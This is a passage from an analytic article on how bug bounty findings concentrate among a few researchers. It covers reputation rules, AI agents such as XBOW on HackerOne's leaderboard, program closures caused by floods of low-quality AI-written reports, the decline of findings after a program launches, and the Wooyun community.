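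HackerOne's current rules no longer give a formula, but they still require an established reputation. HackerOne checks daily whether a private program has reached its target number of reports over the last 30 days, and stops sending invitations when it has. Productive researchers who get in early can therefore delay everyone else's entry by meeting the target.

Past results also affect access to public programs. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a program can set a minimum Signal, a score based on a researcher's last 365 days, between -1 and 7. The usual minimum is 0, and only a minority of active researchers score above 3. Researchers below the minimum share three trial reports across all the programs whose requirements they don't meet. One accepted report restores all three, but a researcher who uses them up without success has to wait 90 days. Leaving duplicates aside, the chance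 of failing all three trials is 12.5% for a researcher whose reports are valid half the time and 51% for one whose reports are valid a fifth of the time.

These rules also limit cumulative advantage, because old successes stop counting. Bugcrowd's *We are consistently asked “How Do I Earn Private Program Invitations?”* uses an even shorter window, requiring at least half of a researcher's submissions in the last 90 days to have been valid. A once-successful researcher who starts filing poor reports can lose access fairly quickly.

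Nine interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that programs don't take researchers without a reputation seriously. Since researchers build reputation by filing valid reports, beginners have a hard time getting started. Yet respondents rated reputation as the second least important benefit of bug hunting. They probably care more about the opportunities it brings, because they ranked invitations to private programs fourth among 13 platform features and the reputation system itself second to last. Reputation can now lead to better pay as well. GitHub (2026) has a permanent invite-only program that gives proven researchers faster responses and higher rewards, including at least $30,000 for a critical flaw.

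### Automated tools on Open Bug Bounty

Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found an enormous productivity gap between researchers on Open Bug Bounty, a platform that paid nothing. Researchers could report flaws in any website, whether or not its owner had signed up. Nearly all the reports concerned cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in a site visitor's browser.

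Between 2015 and October 2017, 703 researchers disclosed 158,794 flaws. The mean was 226 per researcher, but the median was 10, and 19% of researchers disclosed only one. The most productive researcher disclosed over 23,000, more than 14% of the total.

Ruohonen and Allodi concluded that people couldn't have found so many flaws by inspecting websites manually. That is surely right for the leader, who would have had to find more than 20 a day by hand for almost three years. The choice of websites also points to automation. The most productive quarter of researchers disclosed almost all the flaws in sites too obscure to have a popularity ranking. Someone looking for recognition would probably choose well-known sites, but a tool that follows links will also reach obscure ones.

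The paper infers both automation and a "knowledge gap" without direct observation of the tools. It argues that finding one flaw of this type takes little expertise, while building a scanner that works across the whole web takes a lot. If so, automation turned small differences in skill into large differences in findings. A researcher who could build a good scanner found thousands of flaws, while one who was nearly as knowledgeable but worked manually found dozens.

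The Open Bug Bounty data show that a large gap between researchers can arise without cash rewards or private invitations. The first-reporter rule probably mattered little too, since the supply of vulnerable websites was almost unlimited and only about 26% of the affected domains had more than one reported flaw. However, the data cover simple flaws, nearly all of one type. Running a scanner may not be enough to put a researcher ahead in a paid program, especially if the company already runs one.

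### What the data can separate

Bounty records don't show whether a researcher's success comes from skill or from long hours, because they list findings but not the time spent searching without success. Two valid reports a month could come from a highly skilled researcher who works one day a week or from an average one who works full time. To tell them apart, a platform would need to record how long people search, including the many who find nothing.

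The effect of the first-reporter rule is easier to isolate. Platforms know who filed duplicates, so they could recalculate the rankings with full credit for every independent finder. Comparing the two rankings would show how much of the gap comes from being first to report, but it would miss people who saw that a flaw was already public and never reported it.

The effect of invitations is harder to measure, because the researchers who receive them are usually better to begin with. A platform could compare researchers just above and just below the cut-off for an invitation, who should be about equally skilled. If those just above it went on to find far more bugs, the invitations would be the likely reason.

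The shape of the distribution doesn't show why a few researchers come out ahead either. Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution fitted their data slightly better than a power law. Power laws often arise when past success makes further success more likely, and log-normal distributions often arise when an outcome is the product of several independent factors, such as skill, hours and tools. But different processes can produce similar curves, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for any one cause.

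Teams that work under one account are another problem, because each team looks like one exceptional researcher. Since 11 May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to use labelled accounts and to list the people who use them if HackerOne asks. Individuals who merely work together don't count as commercial. If they declare their collaboration on a report, each of them receives full reputation points for its validity. Five collaborators on one valid report receive 35 points in total instead of 7, before any points for the bounty. Declared teams therefore make reputation look more evenly spread.

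### AI agents on the leaderboard

Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the platform let in its first AI agents, which it calls hackbots, in February 2025. By late June, an agent named XBOW, built by a company of the same name, led the platform's US ranking (Abdullahi, 2025, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*). Prins confirmed the result and noted that the ranking measured reputation. TechSpot put XBOW's score nearly 25% above its closest human competitor's.

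XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the total at nearly 1,060 submissions and lists these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or pending | 158 |

Of the 886 XBOW reports with an outcome, 433 (49%) were resolved or triaged, and 245 were marked informative or not applicable. XBOW's claim that program owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue is inconsistent with these figures, which XBOW itself published. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools, so the record is partly the work of people.

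The ranking is also a poor guide to XBOW's earnings, because most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports but usually don't pay for them. XBOW later ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025) then announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard.

On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced that its leaderboard would distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives", so an agent can no longer take a place on the list of individuals. But BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’* reports that 70% of researchers in a HackerOne survey used AI tools, so that list still includes people who use AI.

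Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) gives a validity rate of 49% for autonomous agents. HackerOne counted about 560 valid reports from them in the year to June 2025, which implies around 1,140 submissions. XBOW's own figures are not much lower, at 433 valid reports out of nearly 1,060. If both companies counted the same way, XBOW made about three-quarters of all valid findings by agents, so these were even more concentrated than findings by people.

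There is no comparable count for 2026. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, dates the start of "AI-driven volume" on the platform to February 2026 and says the third quarter set a record, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. In October, the platform moved about 2.4 times as many reports toward a triaged outcome as in the previous October. Lee doesn't say how many of these reports were valid or how many came from autonomous agents.

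### Do agents widen or narrow the gap?

The race example shows that AI could have either effect. In the first row of the table below, the fast researcher and the ten others compete for the same 100 flaws as before. In the second, an agent joins and searches at a rate of 14, but it can find only the 80 common flaws. In the third, there is no agent, but AI tools raise the ten slower researchers' rate on the common flaws to 4 and leave the fast researcher's rate unchanged.

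| Case | Fast researcher | Each of the other ten | Agent | Fast researcher compared with each other one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.9 | 5.7 | – | 7.5 times |
| Agent joins | 31.4 | 2.9 | 40 | 11 times |
| Tools help the other ten | 27.3 | 7.3 | – | 3.75 times |

The slower researchers lose half of their findings to the agent, while the fast one loses only about a quarter. If everyone's rate of finding the common flaws rose by the same factor, the shares wouldn't change. If tools let all eleven find all 100 flaws equally quickly, the gap would disappear.

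The pattern HackerOne reported in 2025 most resembles the second row. In *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins said that agents did well on flaws with predictable behavior, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact ones. HackerOne has a commercial interest in human researchers remaining valuable, and the remark predates the more capable models that Lee links to the surge in reports. If newer agents can also find the flaws that only the best researchers could find before, those researchers will lose much of their lead over other people, and the agents' owners will take the top places.

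Some evidence suggests that tools lead many people to the same flaws. Lee says that duplicate reports have increased in programs covering open-source software because several researchers run AI tools on the same code. Prins expects early adopters of AI to have a significant advantage, though it may not last once most rivals have the same tools.

### Low-quality reports and closed programs

AI has made it much easier to write a report that looks like a finding. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*.

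The open-source data transfer tool curl received about twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that over 15% of submissions had been real vulnerabilities in earlier years but less than 5% since 2025. If 2024 was a typical earlier year, the number of real findings fell by at least a third. The project ended its bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes the project's explanation that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

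Other programs have closed or paused too:

- HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026, and the database maker Turso retired its program in May, as IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* reported. Turso blamed low-quality AI reports. HackerOne said it would reconsider the program's structure as AI speeds up research.
- Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program on 1 October 2026. It said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.
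- Intel suspended a program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* says experts suspect AI-written reports, but Intel hasn't confirmed this.

When a program closes, top researchers lose income too, but those with invitations can move to private programs, which Lee says have suffered less from the surge. Beginners depend on open programs for both their first payment and the record that leads to an invitation.

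Programs that stay open have often become harder to enter. The open-source project Node.js now requires a Signal of at least 1.0, although people below the threshold can still contact its security team through Slack. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring identity verification for bounty submissions. Its AI agents now process close to half of all reports and automatically close those that are clearly invalid. HackerOne also uses researchers' records to prioritize reports. These measures favor people with a good history, though Lee says HackerOne uses the same records to identify promising newcomers.

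Changes in rewards may widen the gap. In May 2026 GitHub said it would reward low-risk findings with merchandise instead of cash, and a month earlier Google had shifted some rewards toward flaws that are hard for automated tools to find, according to IT Brew. If the program in the race example stopped paying for the 80 common flaws, the fast researcher's share of the money would rise from 43% to 100%, even though everyone found the same flaws.

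## How researchers move to newly launched programs

When a bounty program opens, nobody has reported any of its flaws, so researchers who arrive early can be paid for easy findings that would be duplicates in an older program. Findings therefore tend to cluster just after launch, a pattern called front-loading. It is harder to establish whether researchers leave older programs to take part, because most studies count reports per program and don't follow individual people. If they do leave, the same few researchers could dominate one launch after another while older programs lose their attention.

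### The decay after launch

Maillart and colleagues measured front-loading in 35 public HackerOne programs that published the date and amount of each reward. Another 45 public programs didn't publish those details. For each week after a program's first bounty, Maillart and colleagues scaled the number of rewarded reports so that large and small programs were comparable, then took the median of the 35. The weekly number falls roughly as

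t^-0.40

where t is the number of weeks since launch. Week 10 therefore brings about 40% as many findings as week 1, and week 52 brings about 21%. The label on Maillart and colleagues' own graph gives an exponent of -0.34 instead, which would make those figures 46% and 26%. With either exponent, the decline is steep at first and then slows. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, the weekly number falls by only a fifth to a quarter.

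On the fitted curve, the first ten weeks bring only about a third of the first year's findings, and it takes about 18 weeks to reach half. Maillart and colleagues describe a faster start, writing that an initial peak within weeks of launch accounts for the majority of discoveries. Some programs probably had a much sharper peak than the median program, while others had no peak at launch. Twitter's findings came in at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest that publicity or changes to the programs could explain these exceptions, but they had no data to check this.

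In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson found a similar burst in HackerOne data from the winter of 2018–2019. A new program could receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, while the average program received 0.43. The delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws in the first week of its program. Walshe and Simpson attribute the burst to automated tools that quickly find common flaws such as cross-site scripting.

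After the burst, however, they saw a nearly constant rate of discovery instead of a continuing decline. They based this on graphs of cumulative reports for six programs, four of which had a clear burst at the start. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a decline of about a quarter over a year would be hard to see on such a graph.

A program's findings may decline because the flaws run out or because researchers leave, and neither study separates these causes. Suppose 100 researchers find 100 flaws in a program's first week, and the program receives 40 findings in week 10. All 100 researchers may still be searching but finding flaws at 40% of their earlier rate, or 60 may have left while the other 40 find as many each as before. Maillart and colleagues describe the decline as a fall in the probability of finding bugs, but they measured only the number of rewards.

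### Why a researcher might leave

To explain the movement, Maillart and colleagues built a model of what a researcher can expect to earn. Let P_k be the chance that she gets as far as a k-th find, and let R_k be her total reward for k finds. The expected payoff is

U_k = P_k × R_k

In the theoretical model, the chance of each further find falls by a constant factor, while the reward per find may rise. Continuing is worthwhile only if rewards rise fast enough to offset the falling chances. Maillart and colleagues compare this to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. With every toss, the prize doubles and the chance of getting that far halves, so the two effects cancel exactly, which need not happen in a bounty program.

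In the HackerOne data, the chance of a k-th find within one program falls as k^-1.85, and the total reward grows as k^1.40. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the expected payoff falls as k^-0.45. When k counts a researcher's finds across all programs, the chance falls only as k^-1.05 and the total reward grows as k^1.24, so the expected payoff rises as k^0.19.

The table shows what these exponents imply, with the chance, reward and payoff for a single find each set to 1:

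| Finds | Chance of getting that far | Total reward | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in one program | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 |
| 10 across all programs | 0.089 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 40 in one program | 0.001 | 175 | 0.19 |
| 40 across all programs | 0.021 | 97 | 2.0 |

A researcher is about six times as likely to reach ten finds across all programs as within one. To stop the payoff from falling, a program would have to let total rewards grow as k^1.85, where k is the number of finds. Ten finds would then pay about 71 times as much as one, instead of 25 times.

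Part of the difference between researchers' totals in one program and their totals across all programs is arithmetic. Anyone who has found flaws in several programs has a higher total across them than in any single one, whether or not she chose them strategically.

The model also leaves out the time researchers spend searching, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on it. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Late finds in an old program probably take longer, which would make leaving more attractive than the model implies. But a researcher who switches has to spend time learning how a new system works.

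A bigger problem is that the estimated chance of a k-th find is meant to explain why researchers leave, but it already depends on how many leave, because it is based on how many reached that find. A researcher who lost interest after one find lowers the estimate as much as one who searched for months without finding another. Researchers may leave because further finds are unlikely, but their leaving also lowers the estimate.

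The falling payoff also matters less to researchers who have already done well in a program, because they have a good chance of another find without moving. On the same curve, about 28% of researchers with one find reach a second, while about 84% of those with ten reach an eleventh. The model is more useful for a researcher choosing where to start.

HackerOne draws almost the opposite lesson from similar data. In *The HackerOne Success Index*, it advises researchers to get to know one program's code well, because the average payment rises with the number of bugs a researcher has already found in the same program. That may be right, but only persistent researchers receive a tenth payment, and they may have earned more than others from the start. Comparing each researcher's tenth payment with their own first payment would show how much they gained by staying.

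Maillart and colleagues also argue that one person can find only a limited number of bugs in any one program. They put the limit at about 40 bounties in the text but about 400 in a caption. If the limit were 400, hardly anyone would reach it and have to move to another program.

### Whether new programs take reports from old ones

If researchers leave for new programs, existing programs should receive fewer reports in months with many launches. Maillart and colleagues tested this with a regression to estimate how the number of reports each program received in a month changed with the number of programs launched that month, holding fixed the program's age, average bounty and website popularity.

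The regression used 1,212 observations, each covering one program in one month. Thirty-five programs could have supplied at most 945 observations between December 2013, when the platform started according to the paper, and February 2016. The regression must therefore have included more programs or a longer period than the decay curve.

They estimated four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

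| Version | Change in an existing program's monthly reports for each launch |
|---|---|
| Basic | -1.2 |
| Adds the average bounty of the new programs | -1.4 |
| Lets the effect vary with the existing program's age | -2.3 at age zero, -1.0 at 12 months, none at about 22 months |
| Gives each existing program its own baseline | -1.2 at age zero, -0.3 at 12 months, none at about 16 months |

All four versions show a loss that is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that generous new programs draw away more reports is weak. The estimates have the expected sign, but only the one from the last version is marginally significant, at the 10% level.

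Maillart and colleagues had also predicted that older programs would lose more, since their remaining flaws should be harder to find. Instead, the estimated loss shrinks with age and disappears before the end of the second year. After that the regression implies a small gain, but this is probably just a result of fitting a straight line.

They attribute this to the regression measuring losses in number of reports rather than percentages, so a program that receives few reports has little to lose. Another possible reason is that researchers who switch programs easily leave in the first year, so those who remain are mostly people who would stay anyway.

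In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) criticize the regression because a high number of reports to existing programs might lead organisations to launch new ones. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain away the loss, because launches and reports would then tend to rise together and the regression would underestimate the damage from competition.

The regression also contains no information about individual researchers. Suppose an existing program receives 18 reports instead of 20 in a month when a new one opens. Two of its regular researchers may have switched, or two newcomers to HackerOne who would otherwise have started with the old program may have chosen the new one. Activity may also have been low across the platform that month for an unrelated reason. Even if researchers did switch, the regression can't show whether they were leading researchers or people with one or two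 finds.

Wang and colleagues tracked individual researchers, but only within Google. They checked how many moved between the main program and two others, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. Only a handful moved, and they accounted for a negligible share of findings. Google's large reward increase in the main program in July 2024 had no visible effect on how often researchers moved.

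This is the most direct evidence on movement, and it suggests that researchers don't readily follow opportunities from one program to another. It may not apply to HackerOne, however. Wang and colleagues think the researchers probably didn't move because Google's programs cover quite different kinds of software. Many HackerOne programs cover ordinary websites, where a researcher can look for the same type of flaw repeatedly.

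### More researchers and more code

Sridhar and Ng had more data than Maillart and colleagues, including data from private programs. Their data covered August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that new customers don't harm existing ones.

To separate cause from effect, they used the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the preceding nine months. News of breaches may persuade companies to start a bounty program, but it has no obvious direct effect on how many valid reports other programs receive. Launches that follow such news are therefore less likely to be a response to a busy platform. The method is imperfect because the same news might also attract new researchers or lead companies to fix more flaws themselves.

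In a simple regression, each launch was associated with a small but statistically significant drop of 0.04 valid reports a month at an existing program. The breach method gave an estimated drop of 0.07, or 0.15 when each program had its own baseline, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Sridhar and Ng concluded that they had no evidence that new programs harmed existing ones, and suggested that HackerOne had recruited enough researchers and persuaded them to spend enough time to keep up with demand.

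Their estimates don't rule out harm, though. With separate baselines, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.46 reports per launch to a gain of about 0.17. If 20 programs opened in one month, even the central estimate, a loss of 0.15 per launch, would mean three lost reports, and the median program received only four valid reports a month. The basic version of the earlier regression found a loss of more than one report per launch, which is well outside this range. Maillart and colleagues studied public programs, which tend to receive more reports and so can lose more.

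The evidence on program age is stronger. Sridhar and Ng compared each program with itself over time and found that its monthly count of valid reports fell by about 0.13 each month, or 1.5 over a year. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. They interpret this as a sign that bugs become harder to find.

But comparing a program with itself over time can't separate the effect of its age from the effects of changes on the platform. When a program is a year older, the platform also has many more programs. The regression includes the number of launches each month but not the total number of programs that researchers can choose from. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore come from growing competition, although Sridhar and Ng didn't otherwise find an effect of competition.

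A program can delay the decline by giving researchers something new to search. Sridhar and Ng suggest that programs that open more of their code lose fewer reports as they age, but this is a conjecture because they had no reliable measure of how much code each program covered. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to draw attention to major software updates, perhaps by temporarily raising rewards, so that an old program gets another burst like the one at launch.

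Google's experience in 2025 is consistent with this idea. After Google added AI products to its abuse program, the number of bugs rose, and most of the additional reports of exceptional quality concerned those products. Wang and colleagues attribute the change only partly to the new targets, since AI tools for finding bugs and writing reports spread at the same time. They also note that the most valuable bugs in the main program became less frequent later in 2025. Researchers may have already found many of them in the months after the reward increase.

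### Researchers who roam and researchers who stay

For *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar collected the names that 82 programs had credited by August 2015. The programs included company-run ones such as Facebook's and others on HackerOne and Bugcrowd. They matched names, accounts and websites by hand to identify 2,504 contributors. The top 20% received 64% of the bounties, and 67% of all contributors had worked for only one program.

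That 67% overstates researchers' loyalty to a single program, because about 60% of contributors had received only one bounty and so couldn't have appeared in a second program. Of the roughly 1,000 people with two or more bounties, 826, or about four in five, had contributed to more than one program. The true fraction among people who found more than one bug may be somewhat lower, because some programs list a person once per period regardless of how many bugs they found.

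Hata and colleagues then looked for patterns among these 826 people. Most of the active ones contributed to a wide range of programs, mainly for websites and apps. A smaller group concentrated on Chromium's and Mozilla's web browser programs, and sometimes GitHub's. Since the analysis left out everyone who had worked for only one program, it probably understates the number of researchers who stay with one program.

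Seven people answered a follow-up survey. The roaming researchers spent at most six hours on finding and reporting a bug, while most of those who focused on particular programs spent between one day and a week. Some of that was computer time, as two of the focused researchers later explained that they worked several hours a week themselves and left their computers running all the time. Seven answers are far too few to generalize from, but the difference is plausible, because a person who has spent months preparing tools to test a browser has more to lose by switching than one who checks websites for familiar flaws.

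Maillart and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of specialist. Researchers who know one program's software very well have little reason to leave it, while those who know one type of flaw very well have a reason to look for it in every new program. The second kind can therefore be among the most mobile researchers on a platform.

Even researchers who move between programs do most of their work in a few of them. In *Diversity or Concentration?*, Huang, Siegel and colleagues studied 567 HackerOne researchers who had valid reports in more than one program between November 2013 and October 2015. On average, 90% of a researcher's reports went to their three most frequent programs. The average is high partly because anyone who worked for only two or three programs automatically scores 100%.

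The top researchers in that study spread their work more widely than average, while those with a medium reputation concentrated on their favorite programs. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that beginners focus on a few programs first and diversify later. But they compared different people at one time instead of following their careers, so the top researchers may have worked across many programs from the beginning.

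Walshe and Simpson found that the ten leading researchers on Bugcrowd had contributed to an average of 118 programs each. Only 99 programs were publicly listed when the data were collected, so the leaders must have done some of this work in programs that were private or had closed. To contribute to so many, they must have moved between programs often.

Wachs seems to contradict all this. He interprets the rise in reports per organisation, from between two and three a year to nearly four, as growing specialisation. He suggests that active researchers may try many organisations and then settle on the ones they like, and that newcomers may find suitable organisations sooner because they can see how each one has treated earlier researchers.

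His measure, the average number of reports a researcher files per organisation, can rise even when researchers report to more programs. Suppose a researcher files two reports with each of three organisations in one year, an average of two. A few years later she files 16 reports with an older program and one with each of four newly launched programs. Her average is now 20 divided by 5, or four. By this measure she has become twice as specialised, although she reports to more organisations.

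The same example shows how reports to new programs can be front-loaded even when researchers are loyal to familiar ones. If a hundred researchers behave as she does, each new program receives a hundred reports soon after opening and hardly any from the same people later. A study of launches would therefore find that researchers arrive and soon leave. But 80% of their work goes to programs they already know, so a study of individuals would find that they mostly stay with the same programs.

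HackerOne's figures for individual programs are consistent with this. The average program had 16 participating researchers a month, most of them new to the program. Only six were repeat contributors, but repeat contributors accounted for the vast majority of resolved reports and an even larger share of the bounties.

Researchers who work on several programs also often choose similar ones. Wachs drew a network of organisations that shared unusually many researchers in 2020, and organisations of the same kind often appeared close together, including cryptocurrency firms, open-source projects and pornographic websites. He suggests that organisations of the same kind use similar technology. A new cryptocurrency program may therefore compete mainly with other cryptocurrency programs. The average effect of a new program on other programs' reports across the whole platform, which Sridhar and Ng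 estimated, could then be close to zero even if a few similar programs lost many reports.

Companies receive conflicting advice about which researchers to focus on. Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs put their resources into recruiting people who have never searched them, instead of trying to keep those who have already done well. HackerOne recommends making an effort to keep experienced contributors, as do Hata and colleagues. Recruiting new people with different methods may well be the better choice for a website full of common flaws. But a bug in a browser can take a week to find, so a browser program could lose more findings when a few regulars leave than many newcomers would add.

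## What researchers outside the top contribute

The top 7% of paid researchers in *Fixing a Hole* received 39% of the bounties, according to Trail of Bits. The programs would have lost at most 39% of their paid findings without this group and at most 61% without everyone else. The actual losses would have been smaller because the remaining researchers would have found some of the same flaws, but a count of bounties doesn't show how many.

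### The Wooyun community

The best-known argument for the value of the wider community comes from a study of Wooyun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) analyzed three and a half years of Wooyun's records, in which 3,254 researchers filed 16,446 reports. It concluded that more participation brings more diversity, which makes the community better at finding flaws. *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (Schaffhauser, 2015) put this conclusion more strongly, saying that the community as a whole, rather than a few experts, plays a key role in discovery.

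The report counts alone don't support the stronger claim. Zhao and colleagues split the researchers on Wooyun into a "head" group and a "tail" group, each with roughly half of the reports. The head was 191 people who averaged 43 reports each, and the tail was 3,063 who averaged about three, according to Peters (2015), in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. The top 6% on Wooyun had about half of all reports, while the top 7% in *Fixing a Hole* had 39% of the bounties. By this measure, Wooyun relied on its most productive researchers even more than the bounty programs did.

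Peters also writes that top contributors seem to account for only 2 to 4% of reports. This can't refer to the head group, which had about half. She introduces the figure while discussing the person who reports the most flaws to a company, so it is most likely one leading reporter's share. For Wooyun as a whole, 2 to 4% would be about 330 to 660 reports, which one very productive person could have filed. Schaffhauser's statement that the top contributors posted "only a fraction" of the reports may come from the same figure. The lack of a single dominant person is reassuring, but the top 191 together could still matter a great deal.

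The better argument for the tail is that it found different kinds of flaws. Most of the head group specialized in cross-site scripting and SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a website's database, and the head group's findings were slightly more severe on average. The tail found more of the less common types, such as logic errors and ways around access restrictions. If the tail had left, Wooyun would have lost about half of its reports, but probably more than half of those on these rarer flaws.

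Peters also writes that as the community grew, reports of severe flaws overtook reports of minor ones, and little-visited websites began to receive more reports than the most popular ones. Newcomers facing more competition may well have looked for other targets. But websites and search methods also changed over those years, so community growth may not be the only cause.

Zhao and colleagues write that "attracting more white hats to participate is equally helpful" as rewarding top contributors, but that depends on how many people a program can attract. The totals imply that researchers outside the top group averaged 2.7 reports each, so it took about 16 of them to submit as many reports as one average member of the top group. Recruiting 16 casual participants may still be easier than recruiting one top researcher, and some of them may later become top researchers.

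Wooyun also differed from a bounty program in ways that made additional researchers more useful. Researchers could report flaws in almost any organisation's website without its consent, and Wooyun published the reports after 45 days if the organisation failed to fix the problem, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. Reports on Wooyun affected about 70 times as many organisations as the 99 that ran public programs on HackerOne. A newcomer could therefore learn from published reports and look for the same type of flaw on a website that nobody had checked. A company with one website gives newcomers far fewer places to look.

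Zhao told Peters that a preliminary analysis of HackerOne's public data showed very similar patterns. But Grossklags later said at the US Federal Trade Commission's 2016 PrivacyCon conference that reports to most of the HackerOne programs he had tested declined over time, while reports about most organisations on Wooyun increased. He thought the decline on HackerOne showed improving security. If so, additional researchers would have had less left to find there than on Wooyun.

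*A Quick Analysis of Facebook Bug Bounty Program* (2014), a blog post from the Wooyun research project, counted 516 people whom Facebook had publicly thanked for reports. Of these, 402 were thanked in only one year, and one was thanked in every year. The post suggests that the program's value doesn't come only from a few experts, but notes that this is hard to conclude without knowing how many flaws each person found. The 402 also include people who were first thanked in 2014 and had not yet had a chance to return.

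### More researchers and more bugs

Maillart and colleagues tried to measure what additional researchers bring. Across their 35 HackerOne programs, the number of bugs found in a program grows roughly as

h^1.10

where h is the number of researchers taking part. A program with twice as many researchers has 2.14 times as many bugs, or about 7% more per person. This is surprising, since more researchers should mean more duplicates and therefore fewer new bugs per person. The stated uncertainty in the exponent is only 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a value above 1.

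However, this comparison between different programs doesn't show what happens when one program recruits more people. Suppose a small online shop has 10 researchers and 20 findings, while a social network has 100 researchers and 252 findings. Both lie on the same curve with an exponent of 1.10. If the shop recruited another 90 researchers, it wouldn't necessarily get another 232 findings, because its website may have only 40 flaws.

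Grossklags, one of Maillart's co-authors, said at PrivacyCon that popular websites attract more attention, but are often also more complex and offer more services, which gives researchers more places to look for flaws. Maillart and colleagues adjusted for a website's popularity when they estimated the effect of new launches, and found that more popular websites received more reports. They did not adjust for popularity in their estimate of 1.10.

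The exponent may also be high because the data include only rewarded reports, so h presumably leaves out people who searched and found nothing. Everyone counted in h then contributes at least one bug. If large programs have a higher proportion of unsuccessful searchers, the number of bugs per person who searched could fall with program size even though the number per successful person rises.

Top researchers could also produce the same pattern. A program with 200 researchers is more likely than one with 10 to include someone who finds dozens of bugs, and that person raises the average. An exponent above 1 is therefore compatible with the view that large crowds do well mainly because they are more likely to include such a person, which is quite different from the view Maillart and colleagues defend.

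The distribution of findings per researcher within a program has a tail exponent of 1.63, with an uncertainty of 0.07. Under the Pareto formula, the top 1% of researchers would have about 17% of a program's findings (15 to 19% given the uncertainty in the exponent), and the top 10% would have about 41% (39 to 44%). Researchers outside the top 10% would therefore have about 59%.

These shares are based on a distribution with no upper limit, but Maillart and colleagues report a limit of either 40 or 400 bounties per researcher. The table shows what each limit would imply if the same rule applied to everyone, starting from the first find.

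| Upper limit on finds | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 41% |
| 400 | 15% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | 35% |

With a limit of 40, the top 1% would have about half the share that the simple formula gives them. The assumption that the rule starts at the first find is also doubtful, because Maillart and colleagues fitted the exponent to the tail. They combined researchers from all 35 programs, so the shares describe an average pattern and may not fit any particular program.

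### Complements or substitutes

Maillart and colleagues infer that one researcher can't simply replace another, because each can find bugs that others would miss. They build on a theory of software testing by Brady and colleagues, which holds that each tester effectively creates a new environment for the software. A researcher finds the bugs that suit her skills and mindset, then has much more difficulty finding others.

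Maillart and colleagues criticize the ride-hailing company Uber for designing its 2016 bounty program as a way to select and hire strong researchers. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that a company that repeatedly deals with the same supplier, or with similar ones, is better off bringing the work in-house. Maillart and colleagues think this reasoning fails if researchers complement one another, because a few employees can't replace a varied crowd. They also warn that people who don't expect a job offer may stop taking part.

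Whether one researcher can replace another depends on how many of the same flaws they could find, which neither exponent measures. Suppose ten researchers each have five valid reports in a program. Each might have found flaws that nobody else could have found, or all ten might have been able to find all fifty flaws and each happened to report five first. The counts are the same in both cases, but if one researcher leaves, the program loses five findings in the first case and only some time in the second.

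The limit on how many bugs each researcher finds is also weak evidence that researchers complement one another. A researcher who stops after 40 bugs may have run out of bugs that suit her skills, but she may also have moved to a newer program where bugs are easier to find. Maillart and colleagues themselves argue that researchers switch programs for this reason.

Economists call two workers complements if each makes the other more productive. Researchers in a bounty program could be complements if they learn from one another's published reports. An exponent above 1 would be evidence of this if adding researchers caused the increase. With an exponent of exactly 1, researchers would add their findings together without helping or hindering one another.

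A company doesn't necessarily benefit from having more researchers, even if they find more bugs. The theoretical model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* implies that bounties can benefit firms even when hackers are inefficient at finding flaws, but that more participants might make a program less attractive to firms.

### Rediscovery

Rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second person, is what the counts leave out. The loss when a researcher leaves is

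her finds × the share that nobody else would have found

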